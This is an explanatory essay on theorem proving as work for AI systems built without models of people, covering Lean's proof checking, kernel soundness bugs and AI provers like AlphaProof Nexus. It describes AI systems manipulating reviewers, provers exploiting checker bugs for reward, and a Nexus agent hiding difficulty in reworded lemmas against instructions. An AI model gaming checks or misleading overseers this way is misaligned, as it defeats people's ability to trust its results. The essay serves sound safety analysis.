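# Theorem proving and verified software as work for AI systems that do not model people

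## The proposal to build AI without models of people

A theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. In AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, theorem proving is a standard example of valuable work that a powerful system could do with almost no information about people. Some researchers have suggested building systems of this kind, because a system needs knowledge of people to deceive or manipulate them. This raises the question of what an AI system would be useful for if it could only prove theorems, however well it did so.

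The case for such systems comes mainly from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a short essay in which Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged safety researchers to put more effort into designs that work without any model of people. Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Garrabrant was a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, but most of their reasons apply to any system powerful enough to do damage.

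### What a human model is

A human model is any representation inside an AI system of how people think, what they want or what they approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a machine-learning model that predicts very accurately whether a person who reads a description of an outcome would approve of it. They chose this example because what people approve of can differ from what benefits them. People do not fully know what they would want on reflection, and they judge outcomes by what looks good to them, with limited time and partial information. An AI system can learn to predict these judgements because people express them all the time, but accurate predictions of them may still be a poor guide to what people would want on reflection.

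Human modelling is a matter of degree. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a conversation transcribed by Bensinger (2021), Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, suggested a scale from 0 to 10. He thought that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on its task, with physics and engineering low and sales and marketing high. A human-model-free system is therefore one that its builders design and train to hold as little information about people as possible, though it may still hold some.

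When Kumar and Garrabrant made their proposal, most practical safety research relied on human models. Researchers wanted AI systems to learn people's preferences from their feedback, their behaviour or their verdicts on debates between machines. Research that avoided human models was mostly theoretical.

### Reasons for caution

Suppose engineers have built an AGI and want it to design a new city's mass transit system. They are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world, on data about a made-up city. They then test it on a more outlandish made-up city to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. Both times the designs look reasonable, and the system supplies arguments and metrics in their favour. Should the engineers now give it the real city's data and build what it designs?

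Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends heavily on whether the system models people. The engineers judge the designs by how they look. A system that knows about transit but nothing about engineers can produce a good-looking design mainly by producing a good one. A system that also knows what engineers approve of can produce a bad design that looks good, and it will probably do so to the extent that such a design is easier to produce than a good one.

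Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Let G stand for "the design is good" and L for "the design looks good to the reviewers". Then

P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [ P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G) ]

In an invented example, half of all designs are good and reviewers approve every good one. If they also approve one bad design in ten, an approved design is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the system learns what reviewers like, so that they approve nine bad designs in ten, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%. This is barely higher than the 50% chance that a design was good before review, so engineers learn almost nothing from the approval.

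In the second case, the engineers lack an independent audit, which is a check of the system's output against a standard that the system had no chance to learn to satisfy falsely. Kumar and Garrabrant put this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The more information a system's outputs share with the judgement of its auditors, the weaker the auditors' approval is as evidence. They compare it to studying for an exam. If a student practises on past papers instead of studying the subject, the mark reflects skill at passing the exam rather than knowledge of the subject, and the higher the mark, the less useful it is for judging anything else. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

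An audit is not perfectly independent even if the system knows nothing about people. If the reviewers reject a flawed design, the engineers will repair the system and try again, and after enough rounds the version that survives may be one whose flaws the reviewers cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but expect the pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when people reject an output and go back to fix the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimise for approval while it works. The argument also depends on how hard it is to judge quality. The transit plan is a persuasive example because its faults may take a decade to appear. For a task where anyone can spot a bad result at once, a human model would give a system much less opportunity to mislead.

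Kumar and Garrabrant next worry that a team might work out a sound theory of safe AI and then implement it wrongly. Since nobody can count on building exactly the intended design, systems that differ from it by a few bugs should be safe too. They give the toy example of a system that pursues its objective without limit, but with the objective's sign reversed. If the objective was solving puzzles, the system would try to keep puzzles unsolved, but if it was human welfare, the system would try to make people worse off, which is a much worse result. They claim that a powerful system with an abstract goal could still do great harm, but that the very worst outcomes seem to require information about what people care about.

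Manipulation is the best known of these dangers. A system can hide its activity, break into computers or persuade its operators more effectively if it can infer what mistakes people will make and what they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant say that human modelling lies very close to human manipulation in the space of designs. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant said that by "close" he had come to mean mainly that the two are hard for an inspector to tell apart, though he also thought that a system that models people could slip into manipulating them. He guessed that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to tell a system reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people, but he saw no hope of telling a system that uses a model of people legitimately from one that uses it to manipulate them.

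Shah was more optimistic about inspection, and he saw a drawback to avoiding human models. People can give a system feedback on its results, which may have little to do with people, or on its reasoning. Feedback on reasoning could make the system much safer, but it contains a lot of information about the people who give it, so builders who want to avoid human models have to give up most of it. Garrabrant granted that a system trained without this feedback might learn to reason in an alien way that is hard to understand. He regarded this as a different risk from manipulation and did not claim to know which was larger.

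Kumar and Garrabrant also mention that an outsider can threaten people to try to extort something from a system that cares about human welfare. With a pure theorem prover, the outsider could only threaten to reduce the number of theorems it proves.

Their last two concerns are more speculative. The first is "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of beings that exist inside a computation. A detailed enough model of a person might share whatever makes a person matter morally, so a system could create and harm such beings while making predictions. The second is unexpected agents. To predict what a goal-directed reasoner will do, a system may have to search through possible reasoners, and it may end up running one whose goals its builders never chose. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises this risk only slightly.

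Kumar and Garrabrant offer these arguments without experiments and say they do not mean them to be decisive. Some of the arguments are also stronger than others. The worries about audits and manipulation need little more than the premise that understanding people helps in misleading them, which is hard to deny. The worries about mind crime and unexpected agents depend on the further claim that modelling what people prefer tends to produce something human-like inside the machine.

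### Why theorem proving fits

A formal proof is written in a language strict enough for a program to check every step against fixed rules. Proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), are software in which people or AI systems write formal statements and proofs and have the computer check them. A specification is a mathematical description of what a program or device should do. Formal verification means proving that the program or device meets its specification.

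The statement "There are infinitely many prime numbers" mentions no people, and once somebody has written it in a formal language, a small program can decide whether a candidate proof is correct. Builders could therefore train a prover on results alone, using the checker for feedback. The transit system is different, because nobody can describe good public transport without mentioning passengers, and nobody has a program that recognises it. At the 2021 conversation, an audience member asked how anyone would build an AI system that does not model people. Garrabrant's first example was a program for the board game Go, and he suggested that a system might learn mathematics by something like the self-play through which Go programs improve.

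In the formula above, a sound checker brings P(L | not G), the chance that a bad output passes, close to zero. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that AI systems supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend. It argues that people can validate a proof even if the system that produced it is not aligned, that is, does not pursue the aims its makers intended. Checking a proof also takes little compute.

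The proof checker and the prover's ignorance of people are separate safeguards, and a builder could have either one without the other. If the checker already audits the proofs independently, their trustworthiness does not depend on the prover's ignorance of people, because a prover with a rich model of human psychology would have to satisfy the same rules. That ignorance matters for whatever else the system might do, such as looking for weaknesses in the computer it runs on or putting something persuasive into the parts of its output that people read and no program checks.

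The audit is also limited because a proof assistant cannot guarantee that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant, as the 2026 university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* points out. For a famous theorem, many mathematicians can read the statement and agree on it. This is harder for the specification of a large program, where people must still judge whether it matches what was intended. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them, so the task is not wholly free of information about people.

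Theorem proving is the narrowest version of a plan that Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools for inspecting its internals to make sure that it considers nothing else. Hubinger credits Kumar and Garrabrant with the reasons for the plan and expects such a system to be much worse at tricking people. He also points out that it is the only one of the eleven proposals that cannot help align other AI systems, because the system's safety depends on it never thinking about people. It might therefore speed up technology without helping to solve the alignment problem.

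### What the theorems would be for

Kumar and Garrabrant did not know what to do with such a system either. They ask how anyone would get to a better future after solving a complex, well-specified task that is independent of people, and their first example of such a task is theorem proving. Giving a few people, or everyone, a superhuman tool that holds no human values does not obviously lead to a world in which those values are realised.

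The lack of human models that makes such a system attractive also makes it harder to make useful. A system that models people can work out much of what would be useful to them. Without such a model, only humans, or other systems without human models, may turn each useful task into a precise problem that does not mention people. Explicit specifications are fragile because people leave out things they care about. Researchers use human models partly to avoid this problem, by letting the machine work out what its users meant. Kumar and Garrabrant add that some jobs may go better with a model of people, and that if so, developers who avoid human models will fall behind those who use them. They conclude that a team should decide early whether to model people at all, because modelling people is important to do very well if it is a good idea and best avoided if it is not.

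How much a prover would have to achieve depends on the standard. The most demanding one in the AI safety literature is the pivotal act, an action that would end the period in which careless developers could cause a catastrophe with AI. The standard is this demanding because a safe system does not stop anyone else from building an unsafe one. *Pivotal act*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines the term more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Some of its examples would only transform humanity's chances, such as a machine that uploads fifty researchers and runs copies of their minds at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them centuries to work on alignment. The article keeps the definition strict because almost anything can be linked to the fate of the world, for example through economic growth or friendlier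 relations between countries, and a loose definition would include whatever people already wanted to work on.

Most good things do not meet that standard. Arbital lists a cure for cancer and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, as events that are not pivotal. It compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until a red ace (a superintelligence that turns out well) or a black ace (a superintelligence that destroys the world) appears. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Garrabrant sees a small but real chance that a system without human models could meet the standard, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for MIRI, denies that any AI weak enough to be harmless could do so.

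The card that adds one percentage point suggests a weaker standard, useful defensive value. Work meets this standard if it makes a catastrophe less likely or less damaging by enough to justify the work, even if careless developers can carry on as before. Software that is harder to break into might qualify, as might mathematics that gives safety researchers a result they need sooner. Under this standard, a prover counts for less if people would soon have got the same benefit another way, but not because the world is still in danger afterwards.

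## How a machine checks a proof

A proof in Lean looks like a short computer program, because Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. These lines define what it means for a whole number to be even and prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
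  rcases hm with ⟨a, ha⟩
  rcases hn with ⟨b, hb⟩
  exists a + b
  omega
```

In the first line, `Nat` is the type of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), `Prop` is the type of statements, and `∃ k` means "there is a k such that". `IsEven n` is therefore the statement that n is twice some natural number. Learn X in Y Minutes, a collection of short programming tutorials, defines evenness in Lean the same way.

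The next two lines state the theorem. It takes two numbers, m and n, and proofs `hm` and `hn` that m and n are even. It returns a proof that m + n is even. The word `by` introduces tactics, which are instructions for building that proof. The line `rcases hm with ⟨a, ha⟩` extracts from `hm` a number `a` and a proof `ha` that m = 2a. The next line does the same for n, giving a number `b` and a proof `hb` that n = 2b. `exists a + b` then gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n. This leaves the equation m + n = 2(a + b), which `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, derives from `ha` and `hb`.

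### Statements as types

The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, never runs these tactics. It receives the object that they build.

In a programming language, a type is a kind of value, such as whole numbers or text, and a type checker rejects a program that passes text to a function that takes a number. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. Proving a statement therefore means constructing an object of its type, and Lean checks the proof with a type checker.

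A proof that something exists is a pair made up of an example and a proof that the example works, as Sullivan explains in the course notes *Quantifiers*. A proof that 10 is even consists of the number 5 and a proof that 10 = 2 × 5, which the kernel can confirm by calculation. A proof about every number is a function that takes any number and returns a proof for that number. The proof of the theorem above is therefore a function. Given 4 and 6, with the pairs showing that 4 = 2 × 2 and 6 = 2 × 3, it returns the number 5 and a proof that 10 = 2 × 5.

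The kernel receives the statement and the whole function, including every step of `omega`'s arithmetic. It confirms that a + b is a natural number, that each arithmetic rule has inputs of the right types, and that the resulting equation is m + n = 2(a + b). It then replaces `IsEven (m + n)` with its definition, finds that the pair has the type the definition requires, and accepts the proof.

If the author had written `exists a * b` instead, the case of 4 and 6 would have required a proof that 10 = 2 × 6, and no such proof exists. `omega` would have failed. Even if a bug had made it produce a proof term, the kernel would have rejected it for having the wrong type. This is why, according to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, the property that a system proves only what follows from its axioms.

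Isabelle instead uses a design by the computer scientist Robin Milner, whom Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, credits with discovering that a checker need not store proofs. In this design, which Paulson (2026) describes in *Why not just use Lean?*, "theorem" is a protected type in a programming language. Only the rules of inference can create objects of that type, so any theorem in the computer's memory must have come from them. Paulson regards Lean's stored proofs as unnecessary, but a user can export them and have a different program check them again.

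### Why checking is easier than finding

If a prover has thirty plausible moves at each step and the shortest proof takes twenty steps, there are 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, sequences of that length. A checker given the right sequence has to verify only twenty steps. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, so a prover can search forever for a proof that does not exist.

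The proposal to use powerful but untrusted provers depends on this asymmetry. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes language models as tireless but fallible sources of candidate proofs. Their mistakes can waste time, but a checker that works correctly will not accept a wrong proof. With AI help, he proved a sizeable theorem about Turing machines in Lean, which he had never used before.

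A person can check a proof this way without understanding it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to formalise a proof that he had obsessed over for much of the previous year and still had small doubts about. Johan Commelin led a team that verified it in Lean with only minor corrections. According to a talk by Lean's developers, the team did this without fully understanding the proof. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, writes in Asterisk that mathematicians who share a proof checker can build on each other's work without trusting each other.

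Checking even a short proof can be slow, because the proof can require the kernel to calculate an enormous number. In August 2026, Lean's developers (2026) added a default limit of 128 megabytes on the size of a number to prevent this.

### Bugs in the checker

A soundness bug usually shows up as a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from `False`, so the bug makes them all provable.

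On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, who may be the co-author of *Thoughts on Human Models* with the same name, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean and an independent checker, nanoda, both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. It exploited a fault in how Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types, a way of defining data types in terms of other data types, as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. Nanoda did not have this fault but had an unrelated one, as Lean's release notes (2026) explain, and Kumar had shown that a single proof could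 exploit both.

In August, Lean's developers fixed three more routes to a proof of `False`, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. In one, whether the kernel treated two expressions as equal could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. Another overflowed a counter and corrupted the kernel's data, on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Nanoda caught the exploits based on the equality bug and was immune to the memory bug, but it accepted the bogus proof from the third route because Nanoda had the same flaw as the official kernel.

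Like Lean, earlier versions of Isabelle, HOL Light, Rocq and Mizar had soundness bugs. These bugs seem to have done little damage to mathematics. *Talk on Formal Verification* (Carneiro, 2016) quotes Paulson as saying that, as far as he knew, nobody had published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false.

That record suggests that honest users would hardly ever hit such a bug by accident. Lean's developers (2026) say that Selsam's three bugs all need a deliberately constructed input and matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source. But the proposal involves exactly that case. If developers reward a powerful prover for every accepted proof, they also reward it for finding these inputs. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a public wager, one participant bets that trained provers will exploit the checker, because training by reward so often produces models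 that cheat.

The usual remedy is to keep the kernel small, since a short program has fewer places for bugs. Paulson responded to the Collatz case with a blog post titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). But the kernel is only part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people take it to mean. The counter in Selsam's memory bug was part of the software that runs Lean programs. Lean's developers also had to require a newer version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce incorrect results.

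Another remedy is to check a proof outside the program that built it. Lean files can contain code that runs while Lean reads them, and malicious code can interfere with a kernel running in the same process. Patrick Hulin found such a bug in July 2026 with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For possibly dishonest proofs, Lean's developers (2026) recommend a tool called comparator, which exports the proof and checks it separately. Hulin's bug therefore did not affect comparator, although Kumar's bug did.

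Users can also check a proof with several independent kernels. This works very well against accidental errors, because two programs rarely go wrong in the same way on the same input. It works less well against a determined attacker, who can put an exploit for each kernel into the same proof, as Kumar did, or look for a mistake that the kernels share. Each additional kernel still gives the attacker another program to defeat, and people can fix the bugs they find.

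### Unnoticed axioms

Even a correct kernel can accept a false theorem if someone adds a false axiom. Lean lets users declare any statement as an axiom, without proof. If a file declares that every natural number equals 0, then 1 = 0 can be proved, and so can every other statement. Lean marks a finished theorem in the editor with a blue double tick. According to Lean's guidance on validating proofs, the tick means only that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

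Some axioms enter a proof less visibly. Lean users can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which invokes an axiom that can prove any statement. They can also have Lean run a calculation as compiled code, which is much faster than using the kernel, and accept the answer as an axiom. The compiler then becomes part of the trusted base. In *Zulip Chat Archive*, Irving (2025) posted a case where the kernel calculated a 64-bit number as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 but the compiled code gave 1. He combined the two answers to prove `False`. A developer had a fix within five hours.

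In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports another such gap, again outside the kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text. The company used it to make Lean mark as verified a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose actual proof runs to more than a hundred pages.

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the extra axiom in the Fermat "proof". Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, so an additional one is easy to notice. Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`, which *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* recommends for the same purpose. Checking the list requires almost no judgement, but somebody has to remember to run the command.

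### Proving the wrong theorem

None of these remedies helps if the theorem does not say what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose that `IsPrime` is a correct definition of a prime number. For an even number n greater than 2, the conclusion should be the first of these two lines, but a careless author might write the other:

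```lean
∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ n = p + q
∃ p q, IsPrime p → IsPrime q → n = p + q
```

The symbol `∧` means "and", while `→` means "if … then". The correct line requires two primes that add up to n. The misstated line requires only two numbers p and q such that, *if* both are prime, they add up to n. Choosing 4 for both proves this for any n, because 4 is not prime and so the two numbers don't have to add up to n. The kernel and every independent checker would accept the proof, and the axiom audit would find nothing wrong, because the proof is valid even though the theorem is worthless.

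AI systems have made this problem more common. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one without proving the two equivalent. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one user complained about AI-written "proofs" that merely stated a trivial definition.

People made such mistakes long before language models did. In a discussion with Schmalz and others on an Isabelle mailing list, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties".

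Comparator prevents a prover from replacing a hard theorem with an easy one. A person writes the statement in advance, and the tool rejects a proof of anything else, but it cannot check whether the person wrote the right statement.

### How independent the audit is

A proof checker comes closer than a human reviewer to the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, because whether a proof passes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. However, a prover could learn to exploit bugs in the checker without knowing anything about people, and a system built to reason about programs may be very good at finding them. Keeping human models out of the prover therefore does not protect the checker, but engineers can protect it directly with better kernels and independent checkers.

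People still have to judge whether the statement matches what they meant. If they write it themselves, the prover cannot tailor it to mislead them, but a good prover will find any easy proof that their mistakes allow. With the misstated Goldbach conjecture, it would try 4 and finish at once, so a suspiciously short proof is a useful warning. If an AI system also writes the statement, being able to predict what people will overlook again gives it an advantage in misleading them.

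This is still much less to judge than a whole proof. A reader of the Goldbach theorem needs to understand only one line and the definitions of "even" and "prime", however long the proof is.

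## How AI systems learn to prove theorems

Developers can use a proof checker such as Lean to train a prover as well as to check its output. They can have a model attempt millions of theorems and adjust it according to which proofs Lean accepts. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces the approach to GPT-f, which OpenAI built for an older formal language, Metamath. Later researchers moved to Lean and used expert iteration. In this method, a model attempts many theorems, Lean rejects the failed proofs, and the researchers train the model on the rest before it tries again.

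### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, its prover for Lean, in July 2024 and published its methods in the journal Nature in November 2025. Its developers took a language model, a neural network already trained to predict text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Lean proofs written by people. This taught it to suggest plausible tactics. Fine-tuning could not improve the model much beyond this, because people have written very few Lean proofs. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives this shortage as the main limit on earlier work.

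Because the model would find its own proofs, the developers needed to supply only problems. They fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general language model, for autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. They started with about a million problems in ordinary language and produced about 80 formal statements per problem, 80 million in total according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

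These translations did not all have to be faithful. If Gemini turned a hard problem into an easy or false statement, AlphaProof could still train by trying to prove or disprove that statement, and Lean would still check the attempt correctly. A mistranslation does ruin a result that somebody wants to use, as with the misstated Goldbach conjecture.

AlphaProof trained on these statements with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. In Lean, a position is the list of goals that remain to be proved, and a move is a tactic. In the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, the position after `exists a + b` is the single goal m + n = 2(a + b), and the tactic `omega` proves it. The network suggests moves and estimates how promising each position is, and a search explores the promising ones. When Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, training makes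 the network more likely to suggest the moves in it. In the earlier example of thirty plausible moves at each of twenty steps, a network that narrowed the thirty to three would reduce the search to about 3.5 billion sequences.

This is close to the self-play that Garrabrant had suggested. But a Go program playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength, while a prover needs a source of problems of the right difficulty.

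The arithmetic of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, shows why difficulty matters. In a common method, the model writes a group of proofs of the same statement, and each proof i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. The method then calculates an advantage for each proof:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes proofs with a positive advantage more likely and proofs with a negative advantage less likely. If 6 of 24 proofs pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 24 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. This happens about 98% of the time for a statement that the model can prove once in a thousand attempts. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) therefore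 trained its prover, using a method of this kind, only on statements that the model proved in between one-eighth and one-half of its attempts.

A model training on a single very hard problem may never prove it and so never get a reward. For such problems, AlphaProof used what Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call test-time reinforcement learning in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. The system generates millions of variants of the problem, such as special cases or versions with an extra assumption, and trains on them while still working on the original. Some variants are easy enough to prove, and what the network learns from them can enable it to prove the original.

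### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians gave the solutions 28 of 42 points. This was a silver-medal score, one point short of the gold that 58 of the 609 contestants won.

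The systems worked under easier conditions than the contestants. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. People also translated the problems into formal language by hand, because a mistranslation matters in a contest.

AlphaProof also had help from a general model. Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidate answers with the help of Python programs. It found the right answer to all four. A reader quotes this account from the paper in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a Lean forum thread started by AlphaProof developer Eric Wieser.

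Lean rewards a proof for being correct, whether or not people can read it. Another participant in Wieser's thread posted AlphaProof's proof of a problem from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. The proof is a dense block of one-letter names and nested commands, with hardly any indication of its strategy. This may be a mild case of the alien reasoning that Garrabrant thought possible. The proof is still just as certain, but a mathematician would learn little from it.

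### A general model that reads the errors

The design that followed needs no special training. A general language model, like those behind chatbots, writes a Lean file and has Lean compile it. If Lean reports an error, the model reads the message, edits the file and tries again. The network stays fixed and the message is added to its input, whereas AlphaProof's training used Lean's verdicts to change the network itself.

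An error message contains much more information than a reward of 0. If a model makes the `exists a * b` mistake in the proof about even numbers, Lean reports that `omega` failed on the goal m + n = 2(a × b), and the model can correct that line without starting again.

A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and keeps it working, and it can be very simple. The agent in *OEIS Open* (2026) has a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports how much time and money are left. It works on one conjecture until it settles the question or reaches a limit, usually $50 or $200 depending on the set of problems.

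### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) presented the first large test of such agents on unsolved problems. It describes four versions of AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system. The basic agent runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop with Lean and leaves notes in the file on lessons from each failed session. Another version adds AlphaProof, which Gemini can call to fill a gap in a proof. A third, the evolutionary agent, keeps a shared collection of unfinished proofs and builds on the best ones. The full agent combines all these features.

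One of the problems shows how Gemini and AlphaProof divide the work. Let A be the numbers whose base 3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and let B be the numbers whose base 4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). Add every member of A to every member of B. Do the sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, for every large N? This question had been open since 1996. The agent received a Lean file with the statement, a blank for the answer and `sorry` in place of the proof. Gemini answered no and split the proof into smaller claims. AlphaProof proved three of them but not the main one. Gemini then broke that claim into pieces, using the fact that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4, and AlphaProof proved them all.

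This problem comes from a catalogue of more than 1,200 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators left open. Nexus starts from a formal statement, and volunteers had written one for only some of the questions. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 formal statements then available, and it solved nine, or 2.5%. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. Aarhus University, where one of the co-authors works, reports that the agent worked on its own for hours or days.

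For a second test, the team had Gemini translate 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences such as the primes. To guard against mistranslation, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's first few terms. It proved 44 conjectures (about 9%) that reviewers then judged to be correctly translated and previously unproved.

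The agents sometimes found that people had stated a problem badly. Two of the Erdős problems used the word "density" loosely, and the agent found proofs for a reading that nobody had intended. It solved both again after the team corrected them. It also settled a question from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent eventually proved that a counterexample settled that version.

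Each Erdős problem the agent solved cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting what the team spent on the 344 it failed to solve. The agent could make up to 3,000 attempts at a problem before it stopped. Tsoukalas and colleagues call the search for solvable problems "a significant computational investment" but do not give a total.

Lean returns the same result for every unfinished proof, so the evolutionary search needed another way to rank attempts. The team used a cheaper Gemini model to compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. On a sample of unsolved problems, the proofs it ranked highest often contained no real progress. Many moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that was just the theorem slightly reworded, and the agent kept doing this even when its instructions forbade it. Others relied on "established results" that did not exist. Like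 the transit plan that looks good to its reviewers, the proofs looked better than they were once a model's ranking replaced the proof checker's result. The false results were stopped only because the final proof still had to pass Lean's check.

The team then ran all four versions on the nine Erdős problems that the full agent had solved. The basic agent solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two problems, including the one about bases 3 and 4, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any. The comparison if anything favours the full agent, because the team chose only problems that it had solved.

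### Specialised provers and general models

Five months later, in *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested a simple harness from Meta that gives a general model quick access to Lean and has it summarise its progress whenever a submitted proof fails. On five open Erdős problems, one long run of h1 succeeded more often than three runs of the basic Nexus agent, at a lower average cost per success. h1 also did better than the more elaborate full Nexus agent when both used the same Gemini model.

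Specialised provers, trained mainly to write Lean proofs, have fallen behind as well. One of the best that anyone can download is Leanstral 1.5, from the French company Mistral. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs* reports its results. The table compares Leanstral 1.5 and AlphaProof with general models working in a loop with Lean. The general-model results come from Moalla and colleagues, except those in the last row, which come from Tsoukalas and colleagues.

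| Problems | Specialised prover | General model with Lean |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench: 672 undergraduate competition problems | 587 (Leanstral 1.5) | 670 (GPT-5.5) |
| FATE-X: 100 algebra problems at doctoral level or above | 34 (Leanstral 1.5) | 90 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| FC100-solved: 100 research conjectures with known solutions | 50 (AlphaProof) | 78 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| The nine Erdős problems that Nexus solved | 0 (AlphaProof) | 9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

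Larger budgets explain some of this gap. The 90 FATE-X problems that GPT-5.6 Sol solved cost about $38 each, and the longest successful runs of h1 went through 1,123 rounds of revision or lasted 95 hours. But budgets can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, solved 43 FATE-X problems with a limit of about $14 per problem. It also matched AlphaProof's 50 conjectures for less than an estimated 30 cents each.

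A general model's training text may also include solutions to older problems. The 2026 Olympiad is a better test because its problems are too recent for their solutions to be in that text. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six in Lean, with one run per problem. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad.

Elaborate workflows have also lost some of their advantage. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Numina-Lean-Agent, a general coding agent with extra tools for Lean, solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, one more than the specialised Seed-Prover 1.5. For the hardest problem, the agent's developers used a coordinator with several sub-agents, a hint from GPT-5.2 and a budget of $1,000. According to Moalla and colleagues, GPT-5.2 alone later solved the same problem in h1 for $81.52.

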